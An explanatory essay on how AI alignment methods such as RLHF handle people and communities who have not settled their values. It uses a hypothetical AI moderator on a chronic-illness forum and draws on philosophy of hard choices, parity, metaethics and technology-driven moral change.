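# Uncertainty about a community's values in AI alignment

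## What it means to align AI with a community's values

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with what people want or value. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who hands a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) quotes this line as an early version of the problem. Much technical work since then has tried to get a purpose into a machine without distorting it. It is easier to overlook that Wiener's warning presupposes there is a purpose which we really desire, and that the remaining job is to find out what it is.

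A value is unsettled when a person or community has not yet decided what the value demands, or how much it counts against another value. For example, someone asked how far an AI system should put honesty above kindness may have no answer, even after a week's thought. An AI system that serves such people will usually still have to act.

### A forum that has not decided

In a hypothetical case, a peer-support forum for people with a chronic illness has grown too busy for the volunteers who run it, so they bring in an AI moderator. Most of its work is routine, but posts that recommend unproven remedies are harder to handle. For example, a member might write that a strict diet and a herbal extract ended her flare-ups, and urge everyone to try them. The moderator can leave the post up, add a note that the remedy is unproven, or remove it.

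The members care about openness. Many of them joined because nobody elsewhere would listen to what living with the illness was like. They also care about protecting the newly diagnosed, who are often frightened enough to try anything. Hardly anyone on the forum would reject either value, but the members have not decided how to weigh one against the other when they conflict over a post like this one.

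*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) uses social media moderation as one of its main examples because freedom of expression and protection from harm often conflict there. Tzeng and Dignum observe that even a single community may fail to reach consensus.

### Values and preferences

A value is something that a person or group treats as worth upholding or promoting, and uses to judge options. Openness and the protection of the newly diagnosed are both values in this sense. Gabriel and Ghazavi compare two similar definitions: philosophers generally use "value" to mean what ought to be promoted in the world, while the design researchers Friedman and Hendry use it to mean what is important to people in their lives, with an emphasis on ethics. In reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by reward, a "value" is instead a numerical estimate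 of future reward. This usage causes more confusion, and Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that papers in the field use both the ethical and numerical senses but don't always distinguish them. Only the ethical sense is relevant here.

A preference is a ranking of one option over another. A stated preference is one the person gives in an answer, as when a member ticks "add a note" rather than "remove" in a survey. A revealed preference is one somebody infers from a choice, as when the volunteers notice that the same member never reports such posts. Elicitation is any procedure for getting people to express their values or preferences, such as a survey, an interview or a series of paired comparisons.

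Preferences are much easier to collect than values, but they carry much less information. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a thin concept because it records that one option beats another but not why. Two members may both prefer the note to removal, one because adults can judge for themselves, in that member's view, and the other because they think removed advice moves into private messages, where it will have no note. If the forum abolished private messages, the second member might well switch to removal while the first did not, and no one could have predicted this from their original answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that people construct preferences out of their reasons and values, and that a system that learns only the preferences will extend them badly to new situations.

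Alignment research has nonetheless worked mostly with preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) coded 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 for the view of values behind each one. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. A strong tilt towards preferences was to be expected, because the sample came from work citing four much-cited papers, including the ones that established training on human preferences. But much current practice also builds on those four papers, so the figures are probably a fair guide to the mainstream, though a poorer one to the field's margins.

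### Collect, fit, optimise

Developers usually fit a system to what people value through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's answers, fit a model to them, and then optimise the system against that model. Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer training process for language models, which also includes practice on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF remains the part most concerned with what people like.

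Developers collect the answers by showing people two outputs for the same input and asking which is better. On the forum, a volunteer might see the post about the herbal extract with two of the three possible actions, and pick one. This method assumes that the volunteer already has an answer for the question to reveal, and often the response options don't let her indicate otherwise. Lambert describes an early project at the AI company Anthropic that asked people to mark their preference on an eight-point scale running from one output to the other. Because a scale with an even number of points has no middle, nobody could declare a tie, and the developers reduced the graded answers to a choice of one output or the other before training on them. Other interfaces do allow ties. Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of anonymous models, has offered a button for them. But declaring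 a tie means judging the two options equally good. A volunteer who is torn between openness and protection and can't say which should win, as may happen with some hard choices, has not made that judgment or any other, but she still has to select one of the available responses.

Next comes the reward model, a learned function that scores a system's possible actions or outputs by how much people will probably like them. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula that links the scores to the answers:

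$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person who sees the input $x$ prefers output $y_1$ to output $y_2$. On the right, $r(x, y)$ is the score of output $y$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. The probability is 50% if the two outputs have the same score, 73% if $y_1$ scores 1 higher, and 95% if it scores 3 higher. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities match the collected answers as closely as possible.

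Suppose the forum's answers split evenly between adding a note and removing the post. The reward model will then give both actions the same score. But the split could arise because one camp firmly wants the note and an equally large camp firmly wants removal, because everybody finds the two equally good, or because everybody is torn and picks more or less at random. The scores do not distinguish these very different situations. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, formulas of this family treat a person as somebody who attaches a definite worth to each option and then chooses a little unreliably. Such formulas allow for noise in people's choices, but not for people who have no definite answer.

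Developers also tend to pool many people's answers in one dataset. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that fitting a single reward model to such a pool is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each alternative a voter ranks below it. So the forum's members would in effect have voted under a rule that none of them picked, perhaps without knowing that they were voting.

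In the last step, the system produces many outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. This assumes that the scores are a suitable target and that the target doesn't change. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning developed around tasks in which a given action in a given situation earns a fixed reward, whereas human preferences change with experience. Smart and colleagues judged that 53% of the papers they reviewed treat values as static, but two readers of the same paper agreed on this item only about half the time, so the figure is not very reliable. Optimisation also ignores why one score is higher than another. If removal scores only slightly higher than the note, a moderator that always takes the highest-scoring action will remove every post of that kind, applying a firm policy where the members were undecided.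 Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant, skips the separate reward model and trains the system directly on the comparisons, but it uses the same answers and makes the same assumption about them.

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a dataset gathered in advance, from online RLHF, in which developers gather more comparisons during training. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, developers using the original form of the method trained several predictors and asked people about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. This addresses the system's uncertainty about what people would say. More questions reduce that uncertainty, provided that people have an answer to give. Asking the forum's members more questions, however, might only give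 a more exact estimate of how often they choose each side when pressed.

Preference-based alignment has a reasonable defence for modest tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticise the approach, grant that a single score is adequate when people buy groceries or plan a trip, because people readily trade one value against another in such choices. They also argue that people paid to compare outputs are mostly judging whether an output meets a standard they have been given, such as helpfulness or faithfulness to an instruction, rather than expressing personal preferences. On that view, the forum's volunteers would need a clear policy to apply, not settled values of their own. This seems right as an account of the practice, but it doesn't help the forum much, because somebody has to write the policy first and the members have not worked out what it should say about unproven remedies.

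*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos et al., 2025) moves further from the one-time survey. Based on a review of 172 articles, it defines value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents that has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups' values. An ongoing process suits people who are undecided or whose answers change when they are asked again. But the moderator still has to deal with tonight's posts, and it can't learn how from a plan to consult the members again next month.

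### Whose values

Here, a community is the people who use a system or live with its decisions. Technical work has been slow to address such groups. Gabriel and Ghazavi note that most of this work involves one person and one system, and they call for "social value alignment", which would include a range of voices and perspectives. Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the papers they read name no particular group whose values the system should follow. They quote one exception, a 2022 paper in which OpenAI researchers admitted that their procedure had aligned a language model to the stated preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

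It is hard to decide who belongs to the community. Tzeng and Dignum mention a distinction from the design literature between direct stakeholders, who use a system, and indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but feel its effects. The forum has many of both. Members who post every day clearly belong, and people who read for years without posting presumably do too. One of the two values is meant to protect people like someone who was diagnosed last week and has not yet found the forum, but a survey of members won't reach her. Relatives may have to cope when a patient gives up medication for a diet. The company that hosts the forum may also want a say, if only because it fears a lawsuit. The result could easily change depending on which of these people are counted, since experienced members who have learned to sift advice may favour openness more than a frightened newcomer would.

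Gabriel and Ghazavi favour including those whom a technology significantly affects. This rule is sensible but leaves room for argument, because what counts as a significant effect depends on what one counts as a harm. Someone who puts openness first will focus on the effect on the member whose post disappeared, while someone who puts protection first will focus on the stranger who read it and stopped taking her pills. So the forum cannot settle who belongs before asking what those people value, because deciding who belongs already requires a view about what matters.

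Suppose the volunteers agree on a list of people to consult, and those people answer honestly that they don't know how to weigh openness against protection. What kind of uncertainty is this, if it is neither a disagreement between groups nor a lack of information about herbal extracts? What harm does the moderator do if it acts as though they had decided? What else could it do when new posts arrive every hour?

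## What a person may be unsure about when unsure of their values

One of the forum's volunteers reads the post about the herbal extract and says, "I don't know what I value here." She has value uncertainty, meaning she does not know which of her values to act on or how much weight to give each. Several very different conditions fit that description. More information would resolve some of them, but for others it isn't clear that there is anything to find out. A moderator that responded to all of them in the same way, for example by asking her again next week, would often waste her time.

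### What "I don't know" can report

Sometimes she is unsure about a fact rather than about her values. She may wonder, for example, whether the extract is dangerous. If she learned that it stops a common medicine from working, she would take the post down at once, and if she learned that it was no stronger than tea, she would leave it up. A pharmacist could answer her question. She can tell that she is missing a fact by checking whether she knows what she would do under each possible answer. If she does, her values are settled enough for this post.

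She might have the facts and still be unsure how far one may let adults risk their own health. If she thinks that question has a correct answer and doesn't know what it is, philosophers call her doubt moral uncertainty. An argument, a telling counterexample or advice from someone wiser might settle it, but more facts about the extract would not.

Another volunteer might have no opinion about moral truth but be unsure what she herself would endorse on reflection. She leans towards leaving the post up, but she has never read a message from the family of someone who gave up treatment, and she suspects that reading one would make her lean the other way. She can learn what she would endorse only by reflecting, or from a good forecast of the result. That forecast is hard to make because the experiences that inform a person about her values can also change them. Reading the family's message may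 show her what she cared about all along or make her care about something new, and she would find it hard to tell which had happened.

"I don't know" can also mean that she is indifferent. If she is choosing between two equally clear wordings for the note and judges them equally good, she has nothing left to settle and can toss a coin.

She may instead be unsure what a word means. "Protection" could mean keeping members from physical harm, or it could also include sparing them false hope and wasted money. If the extract is harmless but costs a month's rent, whether removing the post protects anybody depends on which meaning she has in mind, and the volunteers can settle that by agreeing on one. Agreeing on definitions does not always settle a dispute, however. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) describes a dispute between Amazon and the American Civil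 Liberties Union (ACLU) over Amazon's face-recognition tool, Rekognition. The ACLU trained the tool on arrest photographs and then searched for matches with members of Congress. It reported false matches, and 40% of the wrongly matched members were people of colour, a disproportionate share. Amazon's researchers replied that the ACLU had set a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such high-risk work. As Dobbe and colleagues read the dispute, both sides valued protection, but Amazon was thinking of its agreements with customers and the ACLU of what vulnerable communities were owed. Even if they had agreed to call these "contractual protection" and "public protection", they could still have disagreed about which should carry more weight in deciding whether the police may use the tool.

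That leaves the volunteer who knows the facts, is clear about her words and has thought the matter through. She finds the note better for openness and removal better for protection, and she can't say that either is at least as good as the other overall. She need not doubt which value is hers, since she holds both. If neither option is better and the two are not equal, she faces a hard choice. It is not obvious that such choices can exist, because when two weights are compared on a pair of scales, either one is heavier or they balance.

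These conditions often occur together, and people don't say which ones apply to them. Someone who has already decided may even claim to be unsure in order to seem open to persuasion or to get a better bargain. Indifference and a hard choice are the easiest to confuse from outside, because in both the person prefers neither option. There is a test that separates them.

### The small improvement test

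The usual example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. During the Second World War, one of his students had to decide whether to join the Free French ($J$) or stay at home with his mother, who had already lost a son ($S$). Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, also stipulates that the student has good estimates of how much he could contribute to the fight and how miserable his mother would be without him. The student still finds neither option better. The test runs as follows.

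1. The student compares $J$ with $S$ and judges that neither is better.
2. He imagines a slightly improved version of joining, $J^+$, in which everything is the same except that he would be a little more useful to the fight. He judges $J^+$ better than $J$.
3. He compares $J^+$ with $S$ and is as torn as before. He does not judge $J^+$ better than $S$.
4. Suppose now that $J$ and $S$ had been equally good. Equals can stand in for each other in any comparison, so whatever is better than $J$ must also be better than $S$. $J^+$ is better than $J$, so it would have to be better than $S$, which contradicts step 3. Therefore $J$ and $S$ are not equally good.

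In symbols, with $\sim$ for "equally good" and $\succ$ for "better than":

$$J \sim S \ \text{ and } \ J^+ \succ J \ \Rightarrow \ J^+ \succ S$$

The student accepts $J^+ \succ J$ but rejects the right-hand side, so he has to give up $J \sim S$. If he had been choosing between two equally good regiments, a slightly better posting in one would have decided the matter, but a similar improvement doesn't settle his choice between $J$ and $S$.

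The philosopher Ruth Chang has done the most to develop the test, and in *Hard Choices* (2017) she attaches two conditions to it. First, all the comparisons must concern the same thing, which she calls the covering consideration. A small cash bonus for enlisting might be welcome, but if money has no bearing on what the student ought to do, adding it does not improve $J$ in the relevant respect and the test goes wrong. Second, the improvement must be large enough for him to be sure that it is one. If it falls within the margin of error of his judgment, it needs to be made bigger. Chang traces the first version of the argument to Ronald de Sousa in 1974, and notes that the statistician Leonard Savage had used a related idea in 1954 as a behavioural test for telling preference from indifference. She also cites experimental work by Messerli and Reuter (2016) that suggests ordinary people make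 the judgments the argument needs.

The volunteer could take the test too, with a better note that also gives the number of a specialist nurse. If she was indifferent between the original note and removal, she should now choose the note without hesitation, so if she is still as torn as before, she was not indifferent. But she must be able to say that she is torn, because forced choices are a poor substitute. Under the standard formula for fitting a reward model, improving one of two tied options by 0.1 in score raises the predicted probability of choosing it from 50% to about 52.5%, and detecting a shift that small would take a great many forced answers.

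Wang argues that the problem lies in AI agents as well as in the form of the questions, because agents built as optimisers cannot draw the distinction. An optimiser that adds up several objectives into one score assumes that, of any two options, one is better or they are equally good. Decision theorists call this assumption completeness, and a hard choice violates it. The main alternative, Pareto optimisation, keeps the objectives separate and returns every option that cannot be improved on one objective without losing on another. It cannot draw the distinction either, because it can return two options when they are equally good, when the choice between them is hard, or even when one is vastly preferable. Wang's example of the last case is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, where each option does better on some objective. Wang accepts that large language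 models need separate treatment, since they can at least describe a choice as hard.

The test depends on the student being right, in steps 1 and 3, that neither option was better. If he was wrong in either step, the test does not rule out that the options are equally good. It also does not explain why he was unable to rank them.

### Four accounts of a hard choice

Epistemicists think the student couldn't rank joining and staying because he didn't know enough. On their account, joining is better than staying, worse, or exactly as good, and he can't tell which. The two may even be equal, in which case $J^+$ is better than $S$ and he has failed to notice. Wang describes this as a minority position, but it has an obvious appeal, because the considerations on each side are so many and varied that it would be surprising if a young man in wartime could weigh them accurately.

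*Hard Choices* answers with a case in which ignorance seems impossible. You are offered lemon sorbet or apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to you right now. You try both and find neither tastier. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but you still don't find it tastier than the sorbet. Your judgment of how things taste to you is about as authoritative as a judgment can be, so there is no hidden ranking that you missed. Chang makes the same point about a patient who must choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache, and whose own judgment settles which hurts more.

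This seems right about desserts, and probably about headaches, but the student has no such authority over what he owes his mother. Chang replies that he can still be practically certain, meaning confident enough given the stakes, just as someone on the way to work can be confident enough that the kitchen lights are off to keep going. She grants, however, that higher stakes call for more confidence, and the student's stakes are very high. So she has a good case that ignorance doesn't explain every hard choice, but her case is weaker for the gravest choices.

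A more popular explanation is semantic indeterminacy, the view that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Many treatments of vagueness allow for several ways of making a vague word precise, which philosophers call sharpenings. Joining is better than staying on some acceptable sharpenings of "better" and worse on others, so it is neither true nor false that joining is better. Formally, a set of rankings replaces a single ranking. The small improvement test then fails at the first step, because the student said that neither option is better when he was entitled only to the weaker claim that neither is determinately better. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, concedes that most philosophers who write on the subject favour some form of this view, and she gives two arguments against it.

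The first concerns what happens when somebody stipulates an answer. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can decide to call him bald, and no question about his hair remains. But if the student decides to call joining "better", he can still ask whether he should join. Chang calls this leftover question "resolutional remainder". A defender of vagueness might reply that the stakes alone explain the discomfort, since nobody likes to settle a grave matter by stipulation. If an inheritance depended on whether Statham was bald, stipulation would seem just as objectionable. This reply has some force, but it doesn't account for the desserts, where little is at stake and calling the pie "tastier" still wouldn't make it tastier.

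Her other argument is about sequences of choices. Suppose the student has a place in $J^+$, gives it up for $S$ because $J^+$ is not better, and later gives up $S$ for $J$ because $S$ is not better either. Each step looks permissible, yet he ends up with something worse than he started with. No single sharpening of "better" would allow this. If $S$ is at least as good as $J^+$, and $J^+$ is better than $J$, then $S$ is better than $J$ and he should have kept $S$. Chang thinks that hard cases do allow it, and that the freedom to change direction at some loss is part of what makes them matter. Others will feel that a student who wanders into a worse version of his first plan has made a mistake. The vagueness account implies that he has, which they may count in its favour.

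On the third account the options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better than the other, they are not equal, and no other comparative relation holds between them. Joseph Raz is the best-known defender of this account, and Chang reads Sartre's treatment of his student this way because Sartre denied that there were any reasons or values prior to the choice. She objects that people often reach a reasoned conclusion in hard choices, whereas they could only plump for one of two incomparable options, which she does not regard as an exercise of reason. Raz had tried to make room for reason with the example of a pear and a banana, which are incomparable as desserts. If you happen to want the pear, he argued, that makes it rational to choose it. Chang replies that if the wanting already counted when you compared the two, Raz counts it twice, and if it did not, he has switched to a different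 choice. Her objection works only for those who share her assumption that a hard choice calls for more than choosing something no worse than the alternative, and many people would not share it.

Chang thinks the options are on a par. Parity is a fourth way for two things to compare, alongside better, worse and equal, and Chang (2002) first argued for it at length in *The possibility of parity*. On this view, a difference in value can have a size without favouring either option. Sorbet and pie differ a good deal as pleasures, because one is tart and refreshing and the other is sweet and comforting, but the difference doesn't make either one better. They are in the same neighbourhood of value, as two essays can both deserve a B when one is original but undeveloped and the other is solid but dull. The following table compares parity with the other relations and gives the response that Chang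 thinks fits each.

| How the options relate | Does the difference favour one? | Does it have a size? | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes | Choose the better one |
| Equally good | No | No, it is zero | Pick either, by coin if you like |
| On a par | No | Yes | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| Incomparable | There is no difference to assess | – | Plump for one, without guidance from reasons |

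Parity, unlike equality, is not transitive. Pie with cream is on a par with sorbet, and sorbet is on a par with plain pie, but pie with cream is better than plain pie. The small improvement test detects this pattern.

The pattern alone doesn't establish parity, because incomparable options would produce it too. Chang uses what she calls the chaining argument to show that options in hard choices are comparable. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is plainly more creative than some hopeless painter, so those two are comparable. Suppose the painter improves in small steps, each along a single dimension, until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang argues that no such step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. The argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which no single grain turns a heap into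 something that isn't one. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that this resemblance defeats the argument, because it relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Chang answers that "comparable" could be vague only if one of the relations that make it up were vague, and she does not think that "better" is vague in such cases. Vagueness theorists dispute that last claim, so her answer is unlikely to persuade them. *Parity and Comparability* raises a separate worry about the principle that a small step can't make a comparable pair incomparable. Of the accounts, parity probably best describes what a hard choice is like for the person making it, but the argument that it must be parity, and not incomparability or vagueness, is not conclusive.

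The accounts lead to different advice. If there is a hidden ranking, the forum's volunteers should keep investigating. If "better" is vague, they may stipulate a policy. If the options are incomparable, further reasoning can't settle which to choose, and if they are on a par, somebody has to take a stand. Dobbe and colleagues apply the same accounts to the design of AI systems and work with parity. They adopt it as a way of looking at design problems, without claiming that it settles the philosophical debate. They favor it because it directs attention to the moments when affected communities clash and no numerical threshold can decide between them.

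### Creating a reason by committing

On Chang's view, taking a stand is more than picking, because it can create a reason. She distinguishes given reasons, which a person finds, from will-based reasons, which a person makes. The student's given reasons include his mother's misery and the needs of the Free French. When these are on a par, he can make a commitment, which here means deciding to stand by a value that then gives him a reason to act on it. If he commits to his mother's need for him, it becomes a reason for staying in a way that it wasn't before, and he may then have most reason to stay. Another student in the same position could commit to the fight and have most reason to go, and neither would have made an error.

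Chang separates commitments of this kind from promises. A promise needs somebody to accept it, and it triggers an existing rule that one should do as one has promised. *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), which uses romantic love as its main example, argues that a commitment itself makes a consideration a reason. A person can withdraw from a commitment the next moment, and nobody has to make one. The student might drift into staying because it is easiest. *Hard Choices* holds that drifting is also rational, because it goes against none of his given reasons, although it leaves him a different sort of agent from one who has committed.

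The obvious worry is that such reasons are too easy to create. John Broome raised it in *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2010) against the more general idea that intentions are reasons. If deciding to do something gave you a reason to do it, then whenever the other reasons were evenly matched, your decision alone would oblige you to do it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Chang's first reply is that the will may create reasons only where given reasons don't settle the choice. Nobody can come to have most reason to murder by committing to it, because the given reasons against murder are decisive. Brunero, in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, calls this narrower position the "tie-breaker" view, lists Chang among its supporters, and presses a version of the objection against it too. Chang would resist the label, because a commitment in her sense is not an intention and parity is not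 a tie. Philosophers disagree about whether the objection works against anyone. Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, distinguishes several versions of it and concludes that they all fail.

Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, presents what looks like the more damaging form of the worry. It must be possible to fall short of a genuine reason. But suppose the student commits to his mother on Monday and leaves for the coast on Tuesday. If he can end the commitment by an act of will, perhaps he has merely ended it, and it is hard to say what would count as betraying it. Chang can reply that commitments have consequences that create ordinary reasons, such as his mother's coming to rely on him. But those are given reasons, and the question was about the reasons he created by committing. Schaab proposes instead that in committing we hold ourselves accountable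 and so come to owe something to ourselves. Schaab also raises another problem with letting the will create reasons by itself. Suppose Jane is choosing between banking and painting, and her given reasons have run out. She could then tip the balance toward banking by committing to the pleasure of disappointing poor people who apply for loans, which is a nasty reason to choose even a permissible career.

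In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang goes on to ask how willing could create reasons at all, and finds explanations that appeal to social practices, principles, interests or values inadequate. One can accept that people treat their own commitments as reasons without accepting her explanation. Even this weaker claim causes trouble for anyone trying to learn a person's values, because a question about those values may have no answer until the person gives one.

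### Whether there is a fact to be uncertain about

The student's question may have no answer, for reasons that don't depend on his particular options. Calling him uncertain about what matters suggests that something matters regardless of what he thinks, and philosophers disagree about whether anything does.

Moral realists accept the suggestion, because they hold that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes. The student can then be 70% confident that he ought to stay, much as a geologist can be 70% confident about the age of a rock. Realism doesn't guarantee that one option is better, since the two might be on a par. Its main difficulty is with evidence. When two careful people agree on every ordinary fact but still disagree about the student's duty, it is hard to say what either has failed to detect.

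Many philosophers, including David Lewis, Peter Railton and Michael Smith, have proposed versions of the view that what is valuable for someone depends on what she would value, or want for her actual self, if she were better informed and thinking clearly. The best-known related idea in AI alignment is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a powerful system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. On such views, a person who is unsure of her values is unsure what she would value or want if she knew more and thought more clearly, which is a fact about her that she can get wrong.

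Joe Carlsmith, who calls this position idealising subjectivism, raised the main objection to it in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). There are many ways to idealise a person, and they need not agree. If the student first spends a month nursing his mother and then reads the testimony of people living under occupation, he may decide to stay, but if he does these in the reverse order, he may decide to fight. Either way he would be better informed than he is now, so we need a standard for choosing which procedure reveals his values. A standard from outside his attitudes begins to look like realism again, and one based on his present values relies on what he was unsure about. Counting only what every reasonable procedure would produce as his values seems a sensible fallback, but it would leave him with no answer in just the cases where he wanted one. Carlsmith concludes that a person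 can choose to treat some hypothetical self as an authority but can't defer for ever, and must at some point decide what to care about. This is quite close to Chang's view, though he reaches it by a different route.

Constructivists also hold that there is a fact about what a person values, but they don't define it by reference to a hypothetical self. For Sharon Street, a person's judgment about reasons is correct if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments about reasons. The volunteer can therefore be mistaken about her own values, just as someone can be mistaken about what follows from a set of axioms. She might insist both that adults should judge remedies for themselves and that the forum must never carry advertisements for them, without noticing that the two are in tension. But if her standpoint implies nothing about how to weigh openness against protection,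 she has nothing to discover on that question. Christine Korsgaard, working from Kant, argues that every rational agent's standpoint implies more than this, including respect for other people. If she is right, fewer questions remain open. Chang objects that Kantians of this kind make the will the only source of reasons and then struggle to explain why it couldn't create reasons for murder.

Expressivists deny that moral judgments are fundamentally beliefs about any such facts. To judge that the student ought to stay is to approve of his staying, plan for it, or have some similar attitude. The view explains well why moral judgments move people to act, but it has more trouble with uncertainty, as Michael Smith argued in *Evaluation, Uncertainty and Motivation* (2002). He observed that an evaluative judgment varies in three ways. The volunteer can be more or less sure that removal is better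 (certitude), she can think it better by a lot or a little (importance), and her confidence can be more or less likely to shift as she learns more (robustness). A desire varies only in strength and stability. If strength corresponds to importance and stability to robustness, then no feature of the desire corresponds to certitude, and expressivists cannot describe someone who is only slightly confident that a great deal is at stake.

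James Lenman replied in 2003 by bringing back the idealised self. On his account, the volunteer's certitude is how strongly she believes that an improved version of herself would want the post gone, and the importance is how strongly that improved self would want it gone. Michael Ridge offered a related answer. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson objected in *Expressivism and Moral Certitude* (2009) that such accounts leave no room for doubt about the ideal itself. Someone who wonders whether even her improved self would be right appears to be asking a real question, and Carlsmith's objection makes that question pressing. In *Normative Uncertainty for Non-Cognitivists* (2012), Andrew Sepielli instead used Mark Schroeder's suggestion that the attitude has two layers, such as being in favour of blaming people for something. Certitude is then how strongly one favours the blame, and importance is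 how much blame one has in mind. This supplies the missing dimension. The account still needs an argument that degrees of being in favour ought to obey the rules of probability, as degrees of confidence do, and that is harder to give when there is no truth for them to match.

### What this means for learning someone else's values

If realism is correct, someone trying to learn the volunteer's values must decide whether to aim at the moral truth or at her beliefs about it. Her answers are evidence about both, though they may be poor evidence about the truth. A system that aimed at the truth might overrule her, which is not what most people have in mind when they ask for a system aligned with them. A system that aimed at her beliefs would need to interpret them correctly. If she is 70% confident that protection should win outright in cases like this one, it doesn't follow that she gives protection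 70% of the weight and openness 30%. She may be quite sure that there should be no compromise, and unsure only which should win. Smith's distinction between certitude and importance is useful here whether or not one is an expressivist.

On the idealised-self view, a person unsure of her values is trying to forecast what her idealised self would value, and an outsider with enough evidence might forecast this better than she can. This makes the view attractive for AI but also risky, because the choice of idealisation procedure passes from her to whoever builds the forecaster. The builder could reasonably ask her which kinds of reflection she would accept as her own, and tell her when the forecasts disagree. Her answers may be unsettled too, so this reduces Carlsmith's problem but doesn't remove it.

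A learner that accepted constructivism would predict less and do more to work out what the volunteer's judgments imply. It would gather her judgments about many posts, find the ones that conflict, and show them to her. If her judgments are consistent but imply nothing about the herbal extract, asking more about what she already thinks won't uncover an answer. If instead her judgments are only attitudes, a hesitant answer could mean that the attitude is tentative, mild or changeable. To tell which, the learner would have to ask separately how sure she is, how much it matters to her and what might change her mind.

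Work can begin before anyone is certain which of these positions is correct, and it would be rash to build a system that works only if a particular one is. Hard choices are possible under all of them, except perhaps for a realist who is also an epistemicist. If the volunteer faces a hard choice between the note and removal, a complete and accurate account of her values does not rank the two. If she later commits to protection, the account becomes outdated, though it was correct when the learner made it. The learner also can't save time by predicting her commitment. On Chang's view, committing creates the reason, so a moderator that predicts she will commit to protection does not have her reason for removing the post until she does.

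## How a group can lack settled values

A volunteer torn between openness and protection can end her own uncertainty by committing to one, but this doesn't settle the question for the forum, because other volunteers and members have views too. A group can lack settled values even when each of its members has them. The members may share a doubt, or each may be sure but disagree with the others. They may have settled views that fail to combine into one, or they may all think alike without ever having adopted a value together. Each situation calls for a different response, but they are easy to confuse in survey results.

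### Shared doubt

New technologies can make a whole group unsure of its values. In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) describe a stage of technology-driven moral change when some or all members of a group no longer know which values to apply, or how to apply them. They call a group morally uncertain when its members are individually or mutually uncertain. They use the term "moral inquiry" for the attempt, usually collective, to resolve this uncertainty by looking for new values and concepts.

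Their clearest case is brain death. Mechanical ventilators, which date from the early 1950s, could keep a patient's heart beating when the brain showed no activity. In 1955 the neurologist C. Miller Fisher described comatose patients for whom he and his colleagues "had no language". Anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance in 1957, and he told them that defining death was a job for doctors. Two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from his statement, one that doctors could do everything possible to keep such patients alive and the other that they could withdraw artificial support. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed criteria for brain death. These quickly became authoritative, although critics complained that the committee had been too concerned with the supply of organs for transplant. The rule that surgeons may take organs only from the dead did not change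 throughout. People had been unsure how to treat a patient on a ventilator because they were unsure whether he counted as dead.

The contraceptive pill, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1960, raised different questions for different people. Students and staff at a public university in California debated whether its health service should provide birth control. Some doctors argued that the pill was not a medical treatment because women took it for social reasons. Many Black women distrusted birth control programmes because of the history of white control over Black sexuality, but they also had to resist Black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children. Nickel and colleagues call this uneven pattern "differential disruption".

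Their third case is the home pregnancy test, which arrived in the late 1970s and let women learn the result before a doctor did. It raised the question of who had authority over a pregnancy, and women who bought the test risked gossip about their morals. But the evidence of shared doubt is thinner here. One husband remembered sniffing the test because he had no idea what it was, which shows ignorance of a fact rather than doubt about values. A practitioner who wrote to a medical journal in 1976 to demand legal limits on "such potentially dangerous kits" sounds sure of their position.

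Nickel and colleagues offer their account as a correction to a theory that Tsjalling Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink published in 2009. On the older theory, morality is mostly unconscious routine. A new technology upsets the routine, people argue about what to do, and the argument may or may not end in a new routine. Nickel and colleagues have three objections:

- Routines can change without any upheaval. People might adjust to the pill much as they adjust to moving from the country to the city, with some difficulty in breaking old habits but no moral perplexity.
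- Upheaval can occur without any change in routine. A chip that let parents select their children's characteristics could disturb people before anyone had used it.
- Change need not run from one shared routine to the next. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in display, gave rise to several conceptions of privacy that existed side by side.

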